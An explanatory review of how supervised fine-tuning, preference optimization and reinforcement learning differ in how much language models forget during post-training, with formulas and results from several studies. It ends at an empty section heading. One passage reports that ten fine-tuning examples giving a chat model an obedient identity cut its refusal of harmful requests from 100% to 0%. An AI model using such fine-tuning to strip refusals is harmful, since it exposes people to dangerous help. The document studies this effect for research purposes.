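# Forgetting in post-training: how imitation differs from preference optimization and reinforcement learning

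## Imitation, contrast and forgetting: the basic ideas

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a neural network to lose existing abilities when it learns something new. Researchers have studied it since the late 1980s. In language models, it is a familiar side effect of post-training. This stage follows a model's initial training on a very large amount of text, and developers use it to teach the model to follow instructions, solve particular kinds of problems or refuse harmful requests. A model trained further on arithmetic puzzles may get better at them but worse at general knowledge, or become more likely to help someone with a crime.

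In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries out answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. RL usually causes less forgetting than training a model to imitate written answers. The reason is hard to isolate because the two methods differ both in who writes the answers and in whether training makes bad answers less likely. Both differences appear in the formulas.

### A model as a set of probabilities

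Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer y gives the probability of that answer, p(y | x). The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, and it replies by sampling from that distribution. Suppose it answers an arithmetic problem with only the correct result 50% of the time, with the correct result and its working 40% of the time, and with a wrong result 10% of the time.

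Post-training changes those shares by adjusting the model's weights. The same weights produce the replies to every other prompt, so an adjustment that helps with sums can also change the model's replies about history or explosives. The model before post-training is called the *starting model*.

### The loss functions

A loss function is a quantity that training drives down. Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), has the simplest one:

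SFT loss = −E[ log p(y | x) ], where y comes from a fixed collection of answers.

E stands for the average over the collection. An answer to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.9 adds only 0.11, so training raises the probability of the answers in the collection. These answers are *off-model data*, whether they come from people or from a different model. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, to write training answers for models less than an eighth of its size. SFT does not explicitly lower the probability of any answer, but other answers become less likely because the probabilities must add up to one.

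Most reinforcement learning for language models rests on the policy-gradient loss, which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set beside the SFT loss:

Policy-gradient loss = −E[ A(x, y) · log p(y | x) ], where y comes from the current model.

Answers that the model itself produces, and that the training run keeps renewing as the model changes, are *on-policy data*. The factor A, the advantage, says how good an answer was. In the plainest version of REINFORCE, a classical RL algorithm, A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with each other:

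A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If one answer in a group of five is correct, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The correct answer gets a weight of 2 and each wrong answer gets −0.5. If four of the five are correct, each correct answer gets 0.5 and the wrong one gets −2. A group with all five right or all five wrong has no contrast, so it contributes nothing. When a program checks the answers, as it can for sums or code, the procedure is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

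The two losses have the same shape. *DeepSeekMath* writes the update of a whole family of methods as one expression, which, leaving aside the averaging over tokens, comes to this:

update = E[ w · ∇ log p(y | x) ], where y comes from some source.

Moving the model's internal weights in the direction ∇ log p(y | x) makes y more probable. The update follows this direction when w is positive and reverses it when w is negative. In SFT, w is always 1.

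*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same identification and objects that SFT gives an answer the model has mastered as much weight as one it cannot produce. The weight w is indeed the same for both, but the whole update shrinks for mastered answers because ∇ log p goes to zero as p approaches 1. Other versions of the common form have more parts. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) adds a switch that turns off unstable updates and a division by a reference probability. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) separates the source of the situations a model trains on from the source of the answers, which matters when a student model acts and a teacher supplies the better action.

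Direct preference optimization (DPO) looks less like the others at first, because it trains on pairs: for each prompt a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an RL objective that includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model p₀, usually the starting model:

DPO loss = −E[ log σ(m) ], with m = β log( p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x) ).

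Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that the developer sets. The margin m measures how much further the preferred answer has risen, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. The update treats a DPO pair as two answers with equal and opposite weights, +β·σ(−m) for the preferred answer and −β·σ(−m) for the rejected one. At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so m is 0 and the weights are ±0.5β. By the time m reaches 2, the weights have faded to about ±0.12β. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this fading, the model could degenerate. The loss depends only on m, so it doesn't require the preferred answer to become more probable in absolute terms.

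SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drops the reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and asks for a fixed lead γ:

SimPO loss = −E[ log σ( (β/length of y⁺) · log p(y⁺ | x) − (β/length of y⁻) · log p(y⁻ | x) − γ ) ].

(The version that Shenfeld and colleagues give for their experiments is a close relative of SimPO, with no length correction and with β and γ both set to 1.) *Contrastive objectives* are losses that raise the probability of some answers and lower that of others, such as DPO, SimPO and GRPO.

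### The two-by-two grid

The common form leaves two things to choose, the source of the answers and whether any weight may be negative. Shenfeld and colleagues arranged four methods accordingly, and DPO fits beside SimPO:

| | Answers from outside the current model | Answers from the current model |
|---|---|---|
| **No negative weights** | SFT | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 |
| **Negative weights** | DPO, SimPO | GRPO |

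A comparison of "SFT versus RL" usually means SFT against GRPO. These methods differ in both row and column, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the result. RL also typically includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which SFT does not, and Chen and colleagues list this as a separate difference.

The column depends on the data, not on the name of the method. Rafailov and colleagues' original recipe for DPO samples both answers in each pair from the reference model. Meng and colleagues did much the same in half of their SimPO experiments. They drew five answers per prompt from the starting model, ranked them with a scoring model, and kept the best and the worst. They call this setup "closer to an *on-policy* setting". In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the SimPO pairs came entirely from sources other than the starting model.

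*Self-SFT* also falls between the columns. It samples answers once from the starting model, keeps the correct ones, and then runs ordinary SFT on them. At the first step these are the current model's own answers, but as training changes the model, they reflect what an earlier version would have produced. *DeepSeekMath*, which calls the method rejection sampling fine-tuning, compared it with a version that keeps drawing fresh answers from the current model (in effect REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0). The two scored similarly early in training, but the version with fresh answers scored higher later. This result concerns accuracy on mathematics, not forgetting, but it shows the effect of the saved answers becoming outdated.

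In the right-hand column the two rows are closer together than the grid suggests. When answers come from the current model, giving every one of them the same weight changes nothing on average:

Σ p(y | x) · ∇ log p(y | x) = Σ ∇ p(y | x) = 0,

because the probabilities sum to one whatever the model's internal weights are. Subtracting the average reward therefore creates negative weights without changing the direction of the expected update for a question. It only reduces the noise, as Shenfeld and colleagues note in an appendix. (Dividing by the standard deviation does change how much each question counts against the others.) With a fixed collection of answers the identity fails, and a negative weight there really does send training somewhere else. "Adding negative examples" is thus a different intervention in the two columns.

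### KL divergence and entropy

To say how far training has moved a model, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Take the model that does sums, and suppose that someone fine-tunes it on bare results without working:

| Answer | Starting model | Trained model |
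|---|---|---|
| Correct, no working | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Correct, with working | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With natural logarithms, KL(start‖trained) is 0.5·log(0.50/0.89) + 0.4·log(0.40/0.01) + 0 = 1.19. In the other order, KL(trained‖start) is 0.89·log(0.89/0.50) + 0.01·log(0.01/0.40) + 0 = 0.48. The results differ because each is an average weighted by the first distribution. KL(start‖trained) averages over what the model used to do. It used to show its working in 40% of replies and now does so in 1%, so that drop has a large effect. KL(trained‖start) averages over what the model does now, so the same drop has little weight. Accuracy is 90% in both columns of the table, so a model's behavior can change a lot without the model getting any better at the task.

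Entropy measures the variety within a single distribution:

H(P) = −Σ P(y) · log P(y).

The starting model's entropy is 0.94, about as much variety as 2.6 equally likely answers would have. The trained model's is 0.38, equivalent to about 1.5. Entropy and KL divergence don't always change together. If training had only swapped the shares of the bare correct result and the wrong one, entropy would have stayed at 0.94 while KL(start‖trained) rose to 0.64.

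The literature calls the two orders "forward" and "reverse" KL, but papers use these names differently because some measure a trained model's distance from the starting model and others from the target that training aims at. Shenfeld and colleagues use forward KL to mean KL(start‖trained). Chen and colleagues use it to mean KL(target‖trained), and they use reverse KL to mean KL(trained‖target). Chen and colleagues' usage comes from rewriting the losses. The SFT loss equals KL(target‖trained) plus the entropy of the target, which training cannot change. The usual RL objective, reward minus β·KL(trained‖start), equals −β·KL(trained‖target) plus a constant, for a target that multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. So Chen and colleagues' association of reverse KL with less forgetting does not contradict Shenfeld and colleagues' finding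 that forward KL predicts forgetting.

The two rewritten losses also have different target distributions. In SFT, the target is the distribution that produced the training answers. In RL, it is the starting model's distribution with the probability of good answers raised. For the sums, with a reward of 1 for a correct result and β at 0.5, the RL target is roughly 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01. Accuracy rises to about 99%, answers with and without working keep their old proportions, and KL(start‖target) is only 0.11.

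### Gain and drop

Chen and colleagues define forgetting using two differences in accuracy. The *gain* is accuracy on the trained task after training minus accuracy before. The *drop* is accuracy before training minus accuracy after, averaged over tasks outside the training. A negative drop means that accuracy on those other tasks improved on average.

The gain and the drop need to be read together. An untrained model has a drop of zero, and a model trained too gently to learn anything has a drop near zero. Chen and colleagues ran Self-SFT at two learning rates (the size of each update step). The lower rate caused less forgetting but did not reach the target-task accuracy of the higher one, even with more passes over the data. Someone who had tried only the lower rate could have reported that Self-SFT is harmless. Methods should therefore be compared at equal gain. Shenfeld and colleagues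 did this by training dozens of models per method under different settings, plotting new-task against old-task accuracy, and comparing the best trade-off each method could reach. When a paper reports only one run per method, the gains may differ. On an instruction-following task, for example, Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 25.2 points from SFT and 18.4 from GRPO, so some of any difference in drop could reflect the extra learning from SFT.

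Average scores can also hide forgetting. If a model starts to miss 15 questions out of 100 but starts to answer 10 others correctly, its score drops by only 5 points. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts these losses and gains separately and subtracts the number expected from guessing. In its example, a fall from 80% to 70% on a four-option test amounts to only about 6 points of forgetting after the correction. Averaging across tasks is even riskier when some of them test safety. Chen and colleagues' other tasks include two safety tests as well as tests of knowledge and reasoning. With five tasks in the average, a 20-point fall on one safety test adds only 4 points to the average drop.

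### Lost or merely unused

A model's accuracy on a test can fall even if it still has the ability being tested. The model may have stopped using the ability by default, or it may have picked up an answer format that the old test marks as wrong. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity. Its refusal rate on a standard test of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten more examples, which paired harmful requests with refusals from the earlier version of the model, brought the rate back to about 99%. The quick recovery suggests that the model had kept the ability to refuse, though ten examples might also be enough to teach blanket refusal from scratch.

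Their controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. They trained a small model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. They then retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Even when they did this at the end of training on the new people, the model scored 96%. The retraining contained none of the facts in the test, so the model must have retained those facts.

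Hidden knowledge can return without any old data. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two sets of invented facts and then on new facts whose answers resembled those of only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly eroded. They trace the collapse to a shift that moves the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers, while leaving their relative positions mostly intact. The shift recedes once the model has learned the new facts, but small changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and destroy knowledge. When the new answers resembled those of both old sets, recall declined steadily, without a collapse or recovery. Hiding and erasure can therefore occur in the same training run, and testing recall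 only once cannot distinguish them.

The drop includes both behaviors the model has lost and behaviors it retains but no longer uses. The difference doesn't matter when someone sends a harmful request, because the model fails to refuse either way. But it affects repair, since a developer may be able to restore an unused behavior with a few examples but has to teach a lost one again.

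## How much each kind of training makes models forget, and what

### Imitation against reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion. They trained each model on one of three tasks at a time. IFEval tests whether a reply obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Each training set held between 10,000 and 13,000 problems, and every run went through its set twice. For SFT, they trained only on the larger Llama model's correct answers. To measure forgetting, they tested each trained model on the other two tasks, a set of harder mathematics problems and two safety sets.

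These are the results for the two larger models, in percentage points:

| Model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
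| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The two smaller models followed the same pattern, with drops of 6.2 to 29.5 points after SFT and −0.6 to 1.6 points after GRPO. Over all twelve combinations of model and task, the drop averaged about 23 points for SFT and 0.5 for GRPO. The largest drop after GRPO (3.4 points) was smaller than the smallest drop after SFT (5.6 points).

Extra learning can't explain why SFT forgot more than GRPO. SFT gained more on IFEval, but in three of the six rows GRPO gained more and still forgot almost nothing. On Countdown, the Llama model gained more than twice as much from GRPO as from SFT.

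Chen and colleagues also tested conversation with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of how often a model's replies beat GPT-4's. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 41.6% of the time before training. After SFT it won 23.5% (trained on IFEval), 11.6% (MMLU) and 0.0% (Countdown). After GRPO it won between 41.2% and 43.1%, depending on the task. The Qwen model's win rate fell from 36.5% to 0.4% after SFT on Countdown, and to 34.6% after GRPO. The models trained with SFT on Countdown had probably begun to treat every message as a puzzle but could still hold a conversation, because two passes over 10,000 number puzzles seem unlikely to have erased that ability.

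A lower learning rate would have only partly reduced forgetting in the SFT models. The earlier test comparing rates of 0.00001 and 0.0001 showed this for Self-SFT. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the table trained on another model's answers at a rate of only 0.000005, and the Llama model still lost 28 to 39 points after SFT.

A fairer comparison gives each method its best settings, as Shenfeld and colleagues did with their dozens of runs. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, then tested what it had kept with six benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. With GRPO, benchmark scores stayed nearly flat as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, how much the model forgot depended on the task. In mathematics, even a small gain came with a sharp fall in benchmark scores. In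 chemistry and tool use, the model kept some of its old ability while its accuracy on the new task was modest, then lost it quickly as that accuracy rose. Stopping SFT early on the chemistry questions could therefore have kept forgetting low, but the model would not have become much better at chemistry.

Chen and colleagues' main GRPO runs included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, while Shenfeld and colleagues used none. Models trained with GRPO forgot little in both experiments, so the penalty can't be the whole reason. Shenfeld and colleagues also found the same contrast in a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm. They trained it to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. None of their six language benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so their curves provide no evidence about safety behavior.

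RL teaches new tasks more slowly than SFT. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2026) used jigsaw puzzles to teach a new task to Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that take both images and text. SFT taught the task quickly but caused severe forgetting. RL took longer but preserved what the models already knew.

### What falls, and how DPO compares

An average over a few accuracy tests leaves out much of what users notice about a model. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) combines 52 measures from 28 existing benchmarks. They cover what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default (how long its replies are, or what it refuses), and how reliably it carries out instructions over several turns or with tools. Thede and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters,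 after training them for legal or medical work with SFT or DPO. For SFT, which they call instruction fine-tuning, they used 60,000 examples, half of them from the domain. For DPO, they used 126,000 preference examples, 40% of them from the domain. This version of DPO belongs beside SFT in the left-hand column of the grid because the preference data was fixed in advance.

They report changes relative to the starting model. A fall from 80% to 72% accuracy counts as a 10% drop, so their percentages can't be compared with Chen and colleagues' percentage points.

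One of their cases shows that the usual tests can miss what a model loses in training. After further training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% higher on IFEval. But its performance across languages fell by 16.4%, and its replies became 4.3% less detailed.

On average, SFT reduced the scores by 12.66% and DPO by 2.43%. The two methods had used different data, so Thede and colleagues ran DPO again under matched training conditions, and the loss was still only 2.71%. The mixture of data is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. However, the comparison doesn't control for how much the models learned, because CapTrack measures what a model loses, and Thede and colleagues report the legal and medical gains separately. The models may have forgotten less under DPO partly because they learned less from it. The measures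 also count shorter replies and fewer bullet points as forgetting, although a law firm might well prefer them. Thede and colleagues warn that some changes are trade-offs and not plain damage.

Style did in fact change the most. In the legal experiments, SFT made Gemma's replies 39.3% less verbose and Llama's 35.8%, and it reduced formatting such as bullets and tables by more than 40% in both families. Other losses are harder to excuse:

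- Performance across languages fell by up to 29.4% after SFT (in Llama) and by about 9% after DPO.
- The share of relevant points that a reply covered fell by 18.5% in Gemma and 14.1% in Llama after SFT.
- Consistency over several turns of conversation fell by 16.6% in Llama and 10.2% in Gemma after SFT.
- Reasoning scores in Llama fell by 8.2% after SFT and 1.2% after DPO.

DPO preserved knowledge well. SFT reduced it by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, mostly because of mathematics and programming. Neither method changed reading comprehension or the handling of long documents much.

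After DPO, Qwen refused 1.1% fewer unsafe requests and Llama 7.1% fewer. After SFT, Llama attempted 17.5% fewer tasks with missing information and Gemma 54.9% fewer, and both increasingly refused them. So DPO's small average loss includes some loss of safety behavior, and a model that refuses more often after training is not necessarily safer.

How much a model forgot depended a good deal on its family. Under SFT, Qwen was generally more stable than Llama or Gemma, although it got worse in other languages. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model also lost more from SFT than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on all three tasks. On IFEval, Llama lost 27.8 points and Qwen lost 5.6. An experiment on one family is therefore a poor guide to how much another will forget.

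Thede and colleagues also applied DPO after SFT, a common order, and it restored part of what the models had lost. Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of relevant points went from 14.1% below the starting model to 4.8% above. Mathematics and multi-turn consistency recovered in part, and programming did so less reliably. Default behavior recovered best, which fits the idea that SFT had left many of these abilities in place but unused. However, 126,000 preference examples are also enough to teach a model to write fuller answers from scratch, so the recovery doesn't prove that the abilities were still there.

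In a smaller test on mid-sized models, GRPO caused about as much forgetting as DPO on average, but some models lost more of their ability to follow instructions reliably.

The legal domain doesn't seem to cause the forgetting. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal data with the same amount of general-purpose data, the models forgot about as much overall, but in different areas. They became worse at refusing unsafe requests and lost less coverage. Removing the general-purpose half of the legal mixture had similarly mixed effects.

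### DPO in a production model

In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a model that Thomson Reuters built by further training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, mainly for legal, tax and journalistic work. They continue pre-training on new text, then apply two stages of DPO, followed by RL. An earlier step that adjusts the model's values also uses DPO. The average score across all their benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5, and they conclude that they almost completely eliminated forgetting, with a mild loss only in coding (from 43.9 to 39.9).

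Their own results also show losses elsewhere. Factuality fell from 76.2 to 73.7. Among the safety tests, the score for resisting adversarial prompts fell from 95.9 to 93.4, and a robustness score fell from 66.7 to 60.3, more than coding did. The safety average doesn't show either fall because political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 97.3. Most of these losses are small for such extensive retraining, but they make "almost completely" a generous description.

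This outcome is weak evidence about DPO in particular, because Chen, Parker and colleagues also rehearsed old material and restricted changes to the model throughout the procedure, either of which could have limited forgetting. Their work isn't independent of CapTrack either. CapTrack's four authors come mainly from the same company, three of them worked on *Thomson*, and the *Thomson* team used CapTrack to monitor forgetting during training. The evidence that DPO causes less forgetting than SFT on legal and medical data therefore still comes from one research group.

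### When reinforcement learning forgets too

The experiments so far mostly trained a model on one new task or domain and then tested abilities it already had. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models on five tasks in a row: medical images, finding a path through a grid, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. The models were versions of Qwen3-VL, which takes images and text, with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. After each task, they tested the model again on all the earlier ones. They also measured what happened to 11 outside benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 4-billion-parameter model, including GSPO, a close relative of GRPO:

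| Method | Average on each task just after training on it | Average on the same tasks at the end | Loss | Outside benchmarks (59.5 before training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 | 50.9 |

The average understates the loss because it includes the fifth task, which came last and so could not yet be forgotten. Accuracy fell most on path-finding. With GRPO, it reached 46.1% and then fell to 11.0% after training on the next task, geometry. With GSPO, it fell from 85.9% to 43.2% by the end of the sequence, and with SFT from 72.8% to 5.7%.

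RL still caused less forgetting than SFT. At all three model sizes, models trained with GRPO lost about half as much over the sequence as those trained with SFT. Part of that gap may come from a difference in training, because Luo and colleagues trained the SFT models to give answers without reasoning but let the RL models reason step by step. The SFT models may have lost the habit of reasoning, which would lower their scores on many tests at once. This difference doesn't affect the finding that RL itself caused a lot of forgetting.

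Several features of the design could explain why RL caused so much more forgetting here than in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The model had learned path-finding only a few hundred training steps before the next task began, and a new skill may be easier to overwrite than one from pre-training. But scores on the outside benchmarks, which tested older abilities, also fell, by 6.4 points with GRPO, so recency can't be the only reason. Luo and colleagues put more weight on unfamiliarity. They chose datasets released in 2025 on which the starting model did poorly, whereas an earlier benchmark for RL on sequences of tasks used data two to seven years older than the model it tested. They also measured how much probability the 4-billion-parameter model gave to the correct answers before training, and it was generally lower on their tasks than on the earlier benchmark's. This supports their explanation,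 but no one has run familiar and unfamiliar tasks through the same sequence with everything else held fixed.

Luo and colleagues' own method, Continual Policy Optimization, avoided much of this forgetting. It records which weights changed most during each task and penalizes further changes to them during later tasks. Adding it to GSPO raised the final average from 55.9% to 67.3%, while the models learned each new task almost as well as without it (69.7% against 70.1%). Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights raised the final average only to 56.2%.

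### Forgetting in released models

Laboratory experiments usually train on narrower data than model developers do. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* compares nearly 30 publicly released models with the versions they came from, using the question-by-question count described earlier. Forgetting was mostly low (less than 10% of the questions, after the correction for guessing) to moderate (10% to 20%). This count doesn't subtract newly learned answers from the losses, so a model with moderate forgetting could still have a drop of zero or below by Chen and colleagues' measure.

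The losses were concentrated in questions about culture and factual knowledge. Mathematics and logic usually improved, often by a lot. Part of that improvement came from starting many of the comparisons with base models, which have had no instruction training and often score below what they are capable of. These models also had little instruction-following ability to lose. By contrast, all the models in Chen and colleagues' and Thede and colleagues' experiments had already had instruction training.

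The survey doesn't separate SFT from RL, because the two looked similar in the models it covers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the controlled experiments, because the released models differ in starting point, data and amount of training, any of which could hide a difference between methods. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL, forgot almost nothing, but it also improved very little, so it may have changed very little overall. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model trained with GRPO forgot across many categories. In the answers inspected, it often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

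Training on narrow data produced the clearest case of heavy forgetting. The OpenCodeReasoner models, trained by SFT on programming problems, forgot a great deal and gained little elsewhere. Some of the loss came from answer format. When the options in a multiple-choice question were numbers, a model would reply with the number instead of the option's letter. The OpenThinker models, trained on a broader mix, forgot less. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* concludes from cases like these that mixing domains appears to reduce forgetting.

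Thede and colleagues' experiments with general-purpose data don't support that. Their test is better controlled, because they changed the data but kept the model and training settings the same, while the OpenCodeReasoner and OpenThinker models differ in many ways. But legal text is more varied than programming problems, so breadth may matter only when the data is very narrow. Among the released models, larger ones tended to forget less, but Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size.

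The table below lists what each kind of training tends to make models forget. The rows come from different tests and models, so they show where losses occur, but the sizes of those losses can't be compared across rows.

| Training | What tends to fall | What tends to hold or improve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on one task or domain | Conversation, accuracy on other tasks, other languages, length and completeness of replies, multi-turn consistency | Reading comprehension, handling of long documents | Chen and colleagues; Shenfeld and colleagues; Thede and colleagues |
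| DPO on fixed pairs | Other languages, some refusals of unsafe requests | Knowledge, reasoning | Thede and colleagues |
| DPO after SFT | Some multi-turn consistency and programming ability stays lost | Instruction following and completeness of replies largely recover | Thede and colleagues |
| GRPO on one task or domain | Little on average; in some models, reliability in carrying out instructions | Conversation, general knowledge | Chen and colleagues; Shenfeld and colleagues; Thede and colleagues |
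| RL on a sequence of unfamiliar tasks | Skills from earlier in the sequence, reading of charts and documents | Some visual mathematics | Luo and colleagues |
| Developers' own instruction and reasoning training | Cultural and factual knowledge; much more when the data is narrow | Mathematics, logic | *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* |

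## Training on another model's answers, on saved answers and on fresh ones

To find out how much forgetting depends on where the answers come from, an experiment has to keep the same imitation loss and change only the data. The answers can come from another model, from the starting model before training begins, or from the current model at intervals during training. Experiments have tested all three sources, but they rarely keep everything else equal.

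### Answers from another model

In experiments published in 2026, researchers trained student models on other models' replies to Alpaca, a collection of everyday chat requests. The students included Qwen3 models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and DeepSeek-V3.1. The teachers ranged from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Most runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions to them. The researchers then tested each student on 200 problems each from IFEval, MMLU, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and a set of olympiad problems.

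The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some did much worse on the two mathematics benchmarks, depending on the pair of student and teacher. They lost more on the harder problems in MATH-500. Removing the few mathematics questions in Alpaca made no difference, so the students weren't just copying bad mathematics. Both mathematics benchmarks need long chains of reasoning, while an MMLU answer in this test was a single token.

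Chen and colleagues' SFT runs also used another model's answers but caused much broader damage, including to conversation. Each of their training sets covered a single task, such as number puzzles, while Alpaca covers many kinds of requests. So the source of the answers can't explain all the forgetting in those runs, and some of it probably came from training on such a narrow task.

### Why long reasoning suffered

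One of the four explanations the researchers tested was that the students got worse by imitating a weaker model. But Qwen students also got worse when they trained on replies from the stronger models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Across all the pairs, a line fitted to the results predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally good. A weak teacher may still add to the loss.

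Another possible explanation was that the teacher's text was improbable to the student, and that fitting improbable text requires large and erratic changes to the weights. But perplexity, the standard measure of how improbable a text is to a model, was only weakly related to the size of the loss. The researchers also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers that the teacher had written. These had higher perplexity than the chat replies but did much less damage.

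The training might also have acted like random noise in the weights, which would make a model worse at everything. To test this, the researchers marked half of the training examples "mode A" and half "mode B" in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Mode A went with the student's own replies and mode B with the teacher's. Afterwards the student did badly at mathematics in mode B and as well as before in mode A. The same weights produce the answers in both modes, so noise can't be the explanation. (The test doesn't show that a student trained only on the teacher's replies would keep its old ability intact, because the mode A examples gave this student continual practice in its own style.)

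The researchers favor the fourth explanation, that the student picks up a style of reasoning it is bad at using. Qwen models normally lay out their mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but they stopped doing so after training on Llama's replies. Their earlier reinforcement learning had taught them to solve problems in their own style, so Llama's style may leave out habits they depend on, such as splitting a problem into steps or checking a result.

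Several results support this:

- A small amount of further training on chat replies that the student had written before it met the teacher usually restored most of its mathematics score. These replies had nothing to do with the benchmarks.
- When the researchers began a damaged Qwen model's solution with some text from the original Qwen, its score rose quickly. The same opening helped Llama models much less, so the text wasn't simply giving away the answers.
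- Qwen3 models that can switch their reasoning on and off lost less when they trained on replies with the reasoning off and took the tests with it on. The training had not touched the style of their reasoning.

The number lists are also consistent with this, since they contain no reasoning to imitate. So is a test in which inoculation prompting (explaining away an unwanted behavior in the training prompt) protected some student models but not others.

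The recovery from unrelated chat replies is the strongest evidence, because a small set of everyday conversations could hardly have retaught olympiad mathematics. However, when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the Qwen students recovered fully but the 70-billion-parameter Llama did not. That Llama also did worse in both modes of the two-mode test, so its loss may have been deeper. GRPO on olympiad problems restored only some of the damaged students.

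In a related experiment, reported in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical answers that contained no reasoning. Its accuracy on medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its average reply shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Accuracy probably fell because the model had learned to reason less. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* offers more indirect support. It finds that one model can learn well from another only if the two have compatible patterns of thinking, but this finding concerns how well the student learns, not what it forgets.

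### Saved answers from the starting model

If an unfamiliar style were the whole problem, a model could avoid forgetting by training on its own answers. Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT runs test this, using up to five of the starting model's own correct answers per problem. The table shows the drop in percentage points for their two smaller models:

| Model | Trained on | SFT on another model's answers | Self-SFT | GRPO |
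|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

On average, the models lost 21 points with another model's answers, 17 with their own saved answers (Self-SFT) and less than one with GRPO. In three of the six rows, they lost more points with Self-SFT than with the larger Llama's answers. Self-SFT helped most on IFEval, where the answers are ordinary prose and the two models' styles could differ most. On MMLU and Countdown, it helped little or not at all.

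### Answers renewed during training

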